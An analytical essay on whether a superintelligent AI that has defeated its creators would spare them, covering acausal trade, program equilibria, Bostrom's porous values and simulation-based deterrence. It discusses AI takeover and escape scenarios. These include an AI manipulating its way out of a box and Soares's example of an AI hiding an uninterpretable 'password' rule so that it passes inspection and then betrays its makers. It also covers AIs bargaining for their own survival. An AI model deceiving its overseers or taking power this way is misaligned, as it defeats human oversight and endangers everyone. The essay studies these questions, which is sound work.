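Suppose the way minds learn tends to make superintelligences either ruthless throughout the universe or mild throughout it. The AI's mildness would then be evidence that other superintelligences are mild too. This may be a reason for restraint under EDT, provided the AI does not already know its own temperament, but it is not one under FDT, as in XOR Blackmail. If the stronger entity is instead working through the same argument as the AI, the objection that restraint merely manages the news loses its force, and FDT can recommend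 restraint too. An AI that follows FDT should therefore use a smaller *r* in the ranking model than one that follows EDT, because it counts only the part of the correlation that comes from shared reasoning.

Following EDT could also affect what the AI chooses to find out. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which an EDT agent pays a dollar not to learn whether the million is in the box, because it knows it would take both boxes after looking. By the same reasoning, an EDT superintelligence might avoid learning its place in the ranking or simulating its peers. This is less foolish than John's payment, because it keeps the AI's later self from learning something that would make restraint pointless.

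### Should the AI help everyone weaker, or only those who would do the same?

The ranking argument is phrased as if the AI had to spare all of the weak or none of them, but Oesterheld thinks an agent can safely refuse to help those who would not themselves cooperate on superrational grounds. Every superrational cooperator knows that this rule will never exclude it, so adopting the rule gives it no reason to fear that a stronger entity will exclude it in turn. Excluding anyone else is risky, because an agent that searches for exclusions in its own favour has evidence that others are searching for exclusions in theirs.

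On this view, the AI should not consider whether its creators can repay it. Oesterheld imagines a man named Luca, who believes that conscious experience can't arise in worlds that run on computation alone. Luca can easily do something for the values of reasoners in those worlds, but they can do nothing for him. He should still help them, because this makes it more likely that others, including some he cannot help, will do something for his values. Similarly, the creators would have to be the sort of agents who would have spared someone weaker for the same reason if they had been in power.

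Humans may not pass this test. Most of Hofstadter's friends defected, and some who cooperated did so for reasons unrelated to superrationality. Oesterheld leans towards the view that people do not have strong intuitions of this kind in daily life. The way people treat weaker animals would not help their case either. An AI that applied the safe exclusion strictly could conclude that most or all of its creators fall outside the arrangement.

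In the creators' favour, a civilisation contains many agents with different dispositions. Some humans accept the argument, and a more reflective humanity might have adopted it before gaining power over anyone. If the AI judged its creators by what they were likely to become, it would be applying the standard it would want a stronger entity to apply to an AI that had begun by overthrowing its makers. But Oesterheld's rule doesn't settle whether to count present dispositions or likely future ones. An AI that prefers paperclips to people has a motive to count only present dispositions, and it can do so safely as long as it expects to pass that stricter test itself.

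## Can defeated creators, or anyone acting for them, take part in an acausal trade?

Unlike ECL, an acausal trade requires each party to make its action depend on what it predicts the other will do. Defeated creators have nothing left to withhold from the AI, but before their defeat they decided whether to build it and let it run. They might have made a kind of trade then, by releasing the AI only if they predicted that it would later leave them a share. If they didn't, a distant party that cares about them might trade with the AI on their behalf.

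### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a precise model of an act that depends on a prediction. Two programmers each submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. If both programmers submit the rule "if the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise defect", both programs cooperate. Neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program, because the other program would then defect, and the most the different program could get is the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

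He also proves that, in any game, programs like these can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. An AI that has overpowered its creators could leave them with nothing, so almost any division meets this condition, including one in which the AI keeps nearly everything.

Comparing texts is also a fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy of the program makes the other copy defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and the process never ends.

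*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's and mutual defection would also be consistent.

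To see why, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If there is a proof of A, the second program finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, because it follows from how the programs work.
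3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. If a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself.
4. So "A and B" has a proof. Both programs find it, given enough time, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem can seem surprising, but its proof is short. It assumes that the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", and it uses a sentence L, defined as "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and by combining the two it can prove S. By the assumption, S is then true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if L is provable, S is true, which is L itself. Since L is now proved, the system can also prove that L is provable, and S follows.

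FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they have different code or use different formal systems. A version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length also works if the limit is high enough. Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other. For instance, a program can cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise copy what its simulated opponent does, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs of this family in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. These programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically.

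FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which cannot be proved within arithmetic itself.

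| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defecting against unconditional cooperators with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the host and the virus are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the virus is cooperating. Nobody would feel obliged to go out and infect their friends in return, because the virus isn't responding to anything its host might do.

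These results do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Barasz and colleagues answer that question with "no, not yet", since their programs exchange source code perfectly and may need impossibly long computations. The results also do not depend on an unusual decision theory. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a CDT agent can also submit a conditional program, because one program reading another is an ordinary causal process. In an acausal trade, the parties never receive each other's code, so each has to work out what the other's code would do.

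### Could the creators bargain over the AI's release?

Unlike a distant partner, the creators can inspect the AI before they release it. Soares argues that this will not help them. He begins with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills the closed box whatever the player is going to do. An LDT agent then takes both boxes. As in Carlsmith's game, a very weak dependence of the box's contents on the agent's choice would be enough to change that choice, but there has to be some. An LDT agent also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would have "cooperated" anyway.

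Soares then imagines a human who has a paperclip maximiser in a box and will release it in return for half the universe. He expects the AI to manipulate its way out, or some bureaucracy to release it because a competitor is close behind. Even if neither happens, the human cannot take anything back once the AI is free, so the AI has a reason to hand over half the universe only if its release depended on whether it would do so.

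A simple model makes the condition exact. Let *h* be the probability that the humans release the AI if it is going to pay, and *t* the probability that they release it if it is going to cheat. The price is a share *s* of everything the AI will control. An AI that pays can expect *h*(1 − *s*), and one that cheats can expect *t*. Paying is better when

*s* < 1 − *t*/*h*.

If the humans release an honest AI with probability 0.9 and a cheat with probability 0.6, the AI should be willing to give them up to a third of the universe. Soares doubts that they could tell the two apart even this well. He imagines them looking at code they only partly understand and guessing that they have a 50 per cent chance of getting half the universe. An expected quarter might sound better than anything the next AI would offer, so they release this one. But they would also have released a cheat that looked the same.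 Although they thought they were bargaining, they responded to the AI's honesty no more than the rock would, so *t* equals *h* and the AI has no reason to give them anything.

The comparison has to be between two versions of the same AI. Humans may well be more likely to approve aligned AIs than misaligned ones overall, but this gives a particular misaligned AI no reason to keep its side of the trade. Its incentive depends on whether the humans could tell what it in particular would do.

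Soares's example of a hidden password shows how an AI might exploit this. The AI adds parts to its mind that its makers can't follow. They find the rest broadly understandable and cooperative, so they release it. The added parts contain a rule that the AI cooperates only with agents that understand it well enough to know that the password is "potato". An alien superintelligence reads the same mind, finds the rule and gives the password, so the AI cooperates with it. The AI defects against its makers, who never noticed the rule, and takes everything from them while keeping its ability to trade with competent partners. An AI made of billions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret may not need to add anything.

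Asking for much less ought to help. By Soares's estimate, one star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. With *s* that small, the AI should honor the deal even if cheating would have reduced its chance of release by only slightly more than one part in 10²⁴. Soares thinks the AI could rule out even a reduction that small. He compares the evidence needed to about 75 independent coin tosses (the exact figure is nearer 80). A superintelligence could scan the humans' brains and reconstruct what they examined, and it might then be nearly certain that they had been looking in the wrong place.

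Soares presents this as a guess, and it is the most speculative step in his argument. The AI can be no more confident that the humans' decision was independent of its own than it is in its account of dependence, and logical decision theory still lacks a full account. But this doubt doesn't clearly help the creators, because a mistake the AI hasn't thought of could just as well favour using the star system for something else.

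Even humans who could detect cheating would also have to see how large a share the AI was going to give them, and describe what they wanted in terms the AI could not misread. Soares points out that even an order for diamonds leaves much unspecified, and a good future for humanity is far harder to define. If a rival team were close behind, the AI might instead bargain with that team's AI, which could settle for less than the humans would.

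Soares concludes that anyone able to make this bargain would not need it. To verify the bargain, the humans must be able to tell that an AI will treat them well because of a deal. It should be easier to tell that an AI will treat them well without a deal, and people who can do that can probably build such an AI. They could also keep the paperclip maximiser switched off unless it wrote them a new AI that they could check and that would use 0.1 per cent of the universe for paperclips and the rest for what humans value.

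This argument is a little hasty, because people who can recognise a good AI may not be able to make one. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding it, and people who could verify a bargain might still run out of time to build an aligned AI. But the bargain is a poor fallback for creators who have failed at alignment, because it requires most of the same skills. It offers nothing to creators whose AI escaped without anyone deciding to release it.

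### Who would punish an AI for exploiting a rock?

Soares allows an exception. Suppose an LDT agent expects one in ten of its opponents to be a rock, and the rest to cooperate only with agents that cooperate with both them and rocks. With the payoffs from Hofstadter's game, an agent that spares rocks gets 3 dollars in every encounter. An agent that exploits them gets 5 dollars from a rock and 1 dollar from everyone else, which averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.40 dollars. So the agent should spare the rocks, and with these payoffs the same is true whenever the rocks' protectors make up more than half of the opponents.

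The hope that decision theory will lead an AI to show restraint depends on this exception. Creators who released the AI without understanding it can't make their past decision depend on its conduct now. Sparing them therefore benefits the AI only if someone else's behaviour depends on how it treats them. That could be a distant civilisation that would give the AI something in return for their survival, or a stronger entity whose decision about the AI follows the same reasoning as the AI's decision about its creators.

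Barasz and colleagues describe programs whose choices depend on how their opponent treats a third party. JustBot cooperates with exactly those programs that it can prove cooperate with FairBot. TrollBot rewards programs that cooperate with one that always defects. One could also write a program that rewards sparing unconditional cooperators, or one that rewards exploiting them. No program can do best against all of these, so an agent's best policy depends on which of them it is likely to meet. Barasz and colleagues do not expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally. They consider FairBot and PrudentBot more natural, and neither program's choice depends on how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators and PrudentBot exploits them, but the two still cooperate with each other. In a world that contained only such programs, an agent would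 lose nothing by exploiting unconditional cooperators.

Soares doubts that the real distribution is any more favorable. An agent should weight potential partners by how much they can offer of what it wants, such as paperclips. He sees no reason to expect many minds with much to offer that also punish the exploitation of rocks, since the best way for a rock to protect itself is to stop being a rock. If many species release AIs without being able to read them, an agent can also gain a lot by exploiting those species. He thinks all the aliens who might object probably could not together offer enough to make up for giving up half a universe.

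Soares applies similar reasoning to friendly civilisations in other universes. In exchange for the creators' survival, they would have to make paperclips in their own universes, although paperclips take the fewest resources to make in the universe the maximiser already controls. Flourishing civilisations take the fewest resources to create where there are friendly AIs, so well-meaning civilisations would do most of their good at home. Any concern they had for distant strangers would also have to compete with other uses of their resources, and Soares asks why anyone would choose to provide a star system for humans rather than giant gold obelisks.

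Much of this argues against the hope of getting half a universe, but sparing the creators would take far less of the AI's resources. Soares agrees that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. If sparing the creators uses 10⁻²⁴ of the AI's resources, their friends need to offer only slightly more expected paperclips than those resources would produce. Even then, if the friends simply want as many flourishing civilisations as possible, they could create more of them at home with the same resources. This objection is much weaker if they want each existing civilisation to survive, because nobody outside the AI's reach can save the original humans without its cooperation.

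Soares thinks a simpler version of the hope relies on aliens the AI might meet. The AI might scan human brains before destroying them and keep the scans in case such aliens will buy them. This requires kind aliens but no acausal reasoning. It isn't restraint, though, because the AI would still have killed its creators.

### Do the replies rescue the creators?

One commenter on Soares's post places his hope in a fully developed form of updatelessness, in which an agent chooses as if it did not yet know which agent it was. Such an agent would have a reason to protect the losers, since it might turn out to be one. This is the most plausible way he can see for decision theory to help, though he doesn't call it likely. Another commenter objects that an AI that already knows its goals has no obvious incentive to reason as though it did not. ECL needs much weaker assumptions, because any decision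 theory that cooperates with a twin may be enough.

This second comment shows that Soares's argument about release does not cover every acausal route, since ECL doesn't require the creators to verify anything. But the exception for rocks remains just as uncertain, because the AI still needs a reason to think that distant agents want defeated creators spared.

Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, disagrees with Soares more directly. He gives only a 2 to 3 per cent chance that the first human-level AI will rapidly improve itself beyond human understanding, and he expects humans to be able to extract what it knows about its own intentions. If he is right, they could decide whether to release it based on whether it would keep its side of the trade. This is an empirical prediction about future research, and Soares has not proved it wrong. Even if it is correct, Soares can still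 answer that people with such good tools should build an aligned AI instead.

Noosphere89 also argues that scarcity disappears in an infinite multiverse. He expects humans and unaligned AIs to have equal bargaining power and get half each, because there would be infinitely many of both. This doesn't follow. There are infinitely many even numbers and infinitely many multiples of a million, but in any long stretch of numbers the even ones are far more common. A commenter similarly objects that dividing one infinity by another gives no definite answer. He suggests weighting civilisations with a measure, which could give the two sides very unequal power even if both were infinite in number.

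The other side of the trade also presents a difficulty, because agents that follow the same decision theory do not necessarily make linked decisions. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, two agents may both use LDT but model the situation differently, or rely on different evidence and approximations. Soares's AI expects to trade with other superintelligences after betraying its makers, so it needs a separate reason to think that its decisions and theirs depend on each other. This weakens both its motive for becoming a reliable trading partner and the case that anyone could offer it something in return for sparing its creators.

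Partners who can predict each other must still agree on terms. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but an AI and a distant friend of its creators could agree to leave the creators anything from a single planet to a galaxy. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that, in games with several cooperative outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot turn the game into a bargaining problem but don't solve that problem.

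### Trading with strangers who exist only in theory

Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series *Acausal trade* considers what such trades would involve in practice. In his model, each agent may or may not exist and is shut in its own room. It can act only there, by giving up some of what it wants in order to produce what another agent wants. Armstrong concluded that most of the obstacles are practical, though he had expected to find subtle theoretical problems.

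One obstacle is that the parties know nothing about each other as individuals. An agent can estimate how often life evolves and simulate what such life might build, but it can't learn that a particular stranger exists. If you are unusual, no distant agent knows it, and you can't tell them. Ignorance about the creators matters less than ignorance about the AI. Civilisations that lose control of an AI might be a common type, and a distant friend could offer something to any AI that spares such a civilisation. But the offer has to serve the AI's goal. The paperclip maximiser stands for an AI with some accidental goal, perhaps a particular microscopic shape that almost no other AI cares about. A distant friend would be unlikely to guess that shape, and would then have nothing to offer.

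Armstrong's own example shows where the "double decrease" in Treutlein's model comes from. Two agents can help each other, and giving *x* units of help reduces the giver's own payoff by *x*²/2. If both certainly exist, each gives one unit, loses 1/2 by doing so, and receives one unit, for a net gain of 1/2. If each thinks the other exists with probability *q*, it gives only *q* units and loses *q*²/2. It expects *q*² in return, because the other agent also gives *q* units but exists only with probability *q*, so its expected net gain is *q*²/2. At a probability of 10 per cent, that gain is 0.005, a hundredth of the gain under certainty.

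Having more partners can make up for this. If helping one partner doesn't make it harder to help another, the gains add up, so a hundred possible partners at 10 per cent each are worth as much as one certain partner. But this only works if the AI can give help in any amount, and it can't spare a civilisation by degrees. If what the AI gets in return is worth less to it than what it gives up by leaving its creators a habitable planet, it gains nothing by leaving them a fraction of one.

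Armstrong lists other factors that could reduce the number of agents in the trade network. Some agents will have incompatible goals, decision procedures or ideas of fairness, and designers may have built others to refuse acausal trade. But he notes that there may be so many potential agents that a great deal of trade happens anyway, and he thinks such numbers are probably necessary to compensate for the guesswork.

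Modelling all these agents also takes resources. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009), Lance Fortnow studies programs whose payoffs shrink the longer they compute. Under such a rule, an agent should stop looking for partners when the next one is worth less than the computation needed to find it. A superintelligence with a galaxy's resources could do a great deal of modelling, and it could use one good model of how civilisations develop for many trades. But it would skip the trades with the least at stake first, and these might include an offer from a few distant well-wishers in exchange for one planet.

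### An AI that others can cheaply influence

The creators could address these obstacles in advance by designing their AI so that distant agents can easily trade with it. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) proposes this as a second-best plan in case nobody works out in time how to give an AI good values. A "Hail Mary" means giving the AI a goal that makes it follow the lead of AIs elsewhere, in the hope that some of them have values closer to ours. Earlier versions had the AI copy what alien superintelligences build, or do what they would tell it if asked.

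Bostrom's new version relies on acausal trade. The AI has a "porous" value, which concerns a vast region of space but takes few resources to satisfy in each part of it. For example, the AI might want every region the size of our observable universe to contain a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. It can't put cookies in distant regions itself, but alien superintelligences there can, using almost none of their resources. In return, it gives them some influence over what it does here. An alien superintelligence that cares about the civilisations that build AIs can use this influence to help humans, even though it knows nothing about any individual on Earth, because the local AI can work out the details.

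A suitable cookie must take few resources to make and be easy for human programmers to specify. It should be unlikely to turn up by accident and hard for a human-level civilisation to discover, so that the AI trades only with superintelligences that can deliver something in return. But a superintelligence must be able to guess what the cookie is. It could produce a septillion (10²⁴) different files and hope that one of them was right, so it doesn't need to guess exactly.

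The cookie would solve the problem of accidental goals, since distant agents could offer the AI a reward that was chosen to be easy to guess. It would also weaken Soares's point about cheap locations, because nobody would have to fill part of a universe with paperclips to influence the AI.

Bostrom suggests mixing the porous value into whatever other goal the AI has. If *U*₁ is the value of the outcome by the AI's main goal and is not negative, its overall utility is

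*U* = *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂) + *εU*₂.

Here *U*₂ runs from 0 to 1 and could be the fraction of independently created alien AIs that have made a cookie. The weight *γ* determines how much the AI cares about cookies, and *ε* is a tiny number that ensures it still cares about them even if *U*₁ is zero. The multiplication ensures that an AI with a lot to gain from its main goal doesn't ignore the cookies.

In Bostrom's example, a failed attempt to give an AI good values has produced a paperclip maximiser that controls 10¹¹ galaxies, with *γ* set at 0.1. He calculates that it would trade away a billion galaxies to get another 1 per cent of alien AIs to make cookies. He then supposes that the aliens capture 1 per cent of this surplus, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1 per cent of the say within that group. This leaves a thousand galaxies for humans. However,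 the first step contains a slip. Raising *U*₂ by 0.01 multiplies the AI's utility by about 1.001, so the AI would give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, which is a hundred million. With the same assumptions, humans would get a hundred galaxies. This is still an enormous amount, but the 1 per cent figures are illustrations, not estimates.

The AI's reason to trade depends heavily on how *U*₂ is defined. Suppose *U*₂ measured the fraction of all regions that contain a cookie, and only one region in 10²⁰⁰ contained a superintelligence. Even if every superintelligence made cookies, *U*₂ would barely rise above zero, so the AI would have almost no reason to trade.

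Bostrom's proposal also indicates that creators can count on little from an AI without such a design. He thinks an ordinary paperclip maximiser might conceivably find no acausal trade profitable, perhaps because it values only paperclips it has made itself. The creators therefore have to install the porous value before they lose control, and it has to survive whatever went wrong with the AI's main goal. Developers today train their systems, whereas Bostrom writes as though programmers could simply add a term to the AI's utility function. Soares argues that nobody knows how to train an AI to pursue a chosen feature of the world. Until someone does, developers will find it much easier to specify a cookie than to get an AI to want it.

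## Could civilisations that survive pay an AI elsewhere to spare its creators?

Bostrom's cookie helps only creators who manage to build it into their AI before they lose control. In an older proposal, which requires nothing special in the AI's design, civilisations that kept control of their AIs would simulate other AIs that have just overpowered their makers and reward those that show restraint. A real AI in the same position would then have a reason to show restraint too.

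### From deterrence to payment

In a 2007 message to the SL4 mailing list, Rolf Nelson describes two possible futures and assumes that nobody can change how likely either is. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to compute some number C to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. Nelson asks what someone alive in 2007 could do to deter it.

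Nelson's answer is to promise publicly that, if the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it in 2050 to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. The copy will run until it thinks it is about to decide humanity's fate. He will let it finish if it spares humanity and computes C harmlessly, but will switch it off before it can compute C if it tries to destroy humanity. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise on the internet and could not tell whether it was the original or the copy. In case these terms are poor, Nelson also promises to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and to act as if he had made that one.

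The philosopher Adam Elga described a similar case in 2004, with people instead of AIs. Dr Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concludes, with some discomfort, that Dr Evil should surrender because he may be the duplicate. Nelson guesses in a 2007 post on his blog, *Adam Elga on deterrence*, that Elga would not back down in Dr Evil's place. An AI might likewise find no fault in the argument and still not act on it.

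Nelson presents his idea as a possible last line of defence and lists ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considers simulations. Its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real, or its goal might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. If it follows something like EDT, it might create many simulated copies of itself. Nelson thinks the idea is unlikely to work, but that the stakes may justify trying it.

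Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* uses his name for it and defines it as a control method in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. An AI that has only just taken over uses a small part of one planet's resources, so a mature civilisation would have the resources to simulate a great many of them. But Bostrom points out that the effect depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to create forty-five virtual paperclips, the AI can achieve it in a simulation as well as anywhere, so the simulators' wishes should matter to it a great deal. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the AI can make far more in a real universe than in a simulation, so it may act as if its world were real even if it thinks it probably isn't.

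Nelson's offer also works only on an AI whose goal can be fully met, since his rogue AI wants to finish one finite calculation. Matolcsi's offer also covers a paperclip maximiser, which always wants more, because the reward is paperclips made outside the simulation.

### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* sets out the scheme in detail:

1. A civilisation keeps control of its AI and spreads through a large part of the universe.
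2. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. If computer simulations turned out not to be convincing enough, it could let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky.
3. In some of these simulations an AI overpowers its makers, and the operators watch what it does next.
4. The AI qualifies for the reward if it stops anyone from building a rival, does the humans no other harm, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes much more intelligent and before it starts testing whether its world is real.
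5. The operators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes as long as it does not torture sentient beings. An AI that harmed the humans can hope for a server to run on at best.

The timing in the fourth step would protect people in an unsimulated world. After changing its code, a real AI can conquer other galaxies, and it will grow increasingly confident that nobody would bother to simulate so much. By then it can no longer abandon its restraint, if self-modification works as Matolcsi hopes.

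If the reward is ten planets, an AI with linear values should spare its creators if it puts the chance that it is in such a simulation above one in eleven, the threshold worked out earlier. If the operators offered a thousand planets, the threshold would fall to one in 1,001.

The AI's estimate of this chance should depend on how many civilisations keep control. Suppose a fraction *w* of them do, and each of these winners runs *n* simulations in which an AI takes over and pays *k* planets for restraint. For every civilisation there are then on average *wn* simulated AIs in this position and 1 − *w* real ones. An AI that cannot tell which kind it is should spare its creators if

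*wnk* > 1 − *w*.

Only the product *nk*, the total number of planets that each winner sets aside, matters. If half of all civilisations keep control, each must set aside slightly more than one planet. If one in a thousand does, each winner must set aside about a thousand planets, and if one in a billion does, about a billion. A billion planets is still a tiny share of the reachable universe, which contains billions of galaxies, so by this arithmetic the scheme could work even if winners are very rare.

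Matolcsi describes the terms he would set, to help the AI guess what its simulators want. He would pay the full ten planets for leaving the humans alone, and deduct something for each person killed in the takeover. He would pay two planets if at least some human population survived in freedom, and also two if the AI killed everyone but kept running conscious copies of their minds. Improvements to Earth could earn another ten. Soares had objected that nobody knows how to specify a good future for humanity. Matolcsi answers that the AI only has to predict what will earn a reward, as it did in training. This seems right for a simple request like leaving people alive, but less obviously right for the improvements.

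He thinks humans could get much more from an AI that cares only about its own survival. The operators would guarantee such an AI's survival if it built a successor aligned with humanity and handed over power to it. The AI could design the successor to protect it, so it would give up almost nothing it wanted. If it only left the humans Earth, it would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most a 25 per cent chance.

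### Do the simulations do any work?

Matolcsi accepts that the scheme is basically an acausal trade. Seen that way, it has the same structure as Oesterheld's coin toss, with tails as the world in which the AI won. An updateless AI would therefore spare its creators even if it knew that its world was real. An AI that is not updateless would spare them only while it was unsure whether its world was real, and the simulations are meant to keep it unsure.

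The scheme also resembles insurance, in that successful civilisations give up resources to save unlucky ones. Matolcsi admits that the word "bamboozle" in his title is misleading, because the AI gets fair compensation. Saving one planet uses up ten that the winners could have filled with flourishing lives, so someone who only wants to maximise total wellbeing should reject the deal. Matolcsi would make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. Soares guesses that the winners will prefer to spend the resources on themselves, since he thinks people can have more than twice as much fun in one big universe as in two small ones. Matolcsi replies that even a small faction could provide the resources for the whole scheme out of its own share. He has promised to do so, though people dispute whether such a promise can bind his future self.

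Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the trade could work but that simulating the AI millions of times is a distraction. The condition above supports him, since a million simulations that each give the AI ten planets are worth no more to it than one accurate prediction that earns it ten million. He also warns that mature superintelligences may retaliate against anyone who tries to fool young ones.

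Matolcsi agrees about ideal maximisers of expected utility, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. It might follow CDT, for instance, which gives it no reason to deal with a trading partner it can't affect, but it would still have a reason to please the operators of a simulation it thought it was in. Matolcsi adds that dividing the payment among many simulations takes almost no extra resources, and that surviving civilisations may have to run simulations anyway to find out what such AIs want. Simulations may therefore be the only way to influence an AI that follows CDT, though they are unnecessary for an updateless one.

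### How rare are the winners?

In the comments beneath Matolcsi's post, Soares argues that *w* could be far too small for any such payment. Somebody who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success should not conclude that it succeeds in a fifth of the quantum branches starting from today. Building an aligned AI may be either within reach of a civilisation like ours, in which case nearly all branches succeed, or far beyond it, in which case nearly all fail. The 20 per cent expresses uncertainty about which is true. An AI that has taken over has evidence that nearly all branches fail.

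Suppose success would have required 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, to go the right way. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would then contain winners. If the AI has linear values, these winners would struggle to buy the losers a single star even if they offered everything they had. Soares uses 75 to mark roughly the point at which the winners could no longer buy a star, not to estimate how far humanity is from success.

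Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider all civilisations roughly similar to ours, including those whose history split from ours 200 years ago, rather than only branches starting from today. They need only be similar enough that his making the proposal is evidence that someone in a more successful civilisation also made it and carried it out. If the surviving civilisations find that survival was rare, they can set aside more planets.

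Soares sees a drawback in looking to branches that split off earlier. People in branches that split off recently are almost the same as the people who died and would care about them in particular, but hardly any of them survived. Earlier splits contain more survivors, but these are increasingly strangers to us and have many more lost civilisations to think about. Matolcsi answers that such survivors also have many more branches of their own, so only the ratio of winners to losers matters. This addresses the problem of numbers but doesn't show that strangers would want to give an AI resources to spare us.

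Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also tried to show that Soares's pessimism does not fit his choice of career. Which child two parents conceive depends on tiny chance events. If Soares's existence makes a takeover less likely by even one part in ten billion, then a single quantum event around the time of his conception changed the odds by that much, which is more than a trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. As recently as ten years ago, a few such events could have spared him an illness and given him an extra week of work, which by the same reckoning would change the odds by one part in ten trillion. If he thought he could make so little difference that 2⁻⁷⁵ was realistic, they argued, he would do more good buying malaria bed nets.

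Soares replied that he chooses his work for the worlds in which it might matter. He agreed that 75 events would very likely be enough if they could begin fifty years ago, but guessed that a doomed world would need more today. Greenblatt called his own argument messy because it averages over hopeful and hopeless worlds. He also said that trade would be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived. The survivors would still have ten billion planets to offer, but the AI may lose much more than a planet by sparing Earth if doing so delays its expansion.

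Soares also objected that the winners cannot look up which civilisations lost, so they have to guess, and most of the civilisations they could imagine never existed. He suspected that these wrong guesses would use up nearly all of the payment. He withdrew the objection while he and Matolcsi were working out the terms of a bet on their disagreement. The winners can sample the kinds of AI that civilisations produce, without identifying any particular lost civilisation. They can also wait until a real species nearby is about to lose control and use its AI as their sample. If an AI can't tell its own case from the samples, AIs like it do better on the whole by accepting the offer.

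Soares still thinks hiding behind a simulation is pointless, because aliens who wanted to save the creators could approach the AI openly and buy them from it.

### Which goals would the winners have to pay for?

Soares also points out that few AIs will want paperclips in particular. Perhaps 1 per cent will, another 1 per cent will want giant gold obelisks, and the rest will have many other goals. The winners would find it hard to work out which of these AIs killed the people they are trying to save. The same problem arose in Armstrong's model, where a distant friend of the creators could not guess the microscopic shape that the AI cared about.

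With simulations, the operators don't have to guess what the AI wants, because they can see it before they pay. Matolcsi thinks the problem also disappears in a pure trade if the winners choose which AIs to pay at random from the same range of goals. Then one payment in a hundred goes towards obelisks, so the obelisk-makers get a hundredth of what they would if the winners paid nobody else. But only one losing AI in a hundred is an obelisk-maker, so AIs with that goal also account for only a hundredth of the planets given up. Their gains and losses shrink by the same factor, and the deal is as good as before. Matolcsi says he is a little worried that he has this argument wrong. It seems sound for an AI that values obelisks wherever they are and whoever makes them, but it fails for one that cares only about those it makes itself.

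Matolcsi worries more about AIs with goals that nobody should help to achieve. He wouldn't mind giving ten planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with rats on heroin, but an AI trained on human data may have strong preferences about people, and some of these may be horrifying. He would then look for a compromise, such as giving thirty planets to an AI that loves fox-hunting if it agrees to hunt robots that cannot feel. Some AIs may want things that allow no acceptable compromise, so they would have nothing to gain from sparing their creators. Matolcsi considers this more likely than most other ways his plan could fail.

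### Why would careful civilisations insure reckless ones?

Insurers avoid customers who are almost certain to make a claim. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker who has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat and now wants to join a cancer insurance pool. He argues that if competent civilisations think a little longer, they will find that they were never in much danger and see no reason to share a pool with civilisations that were.

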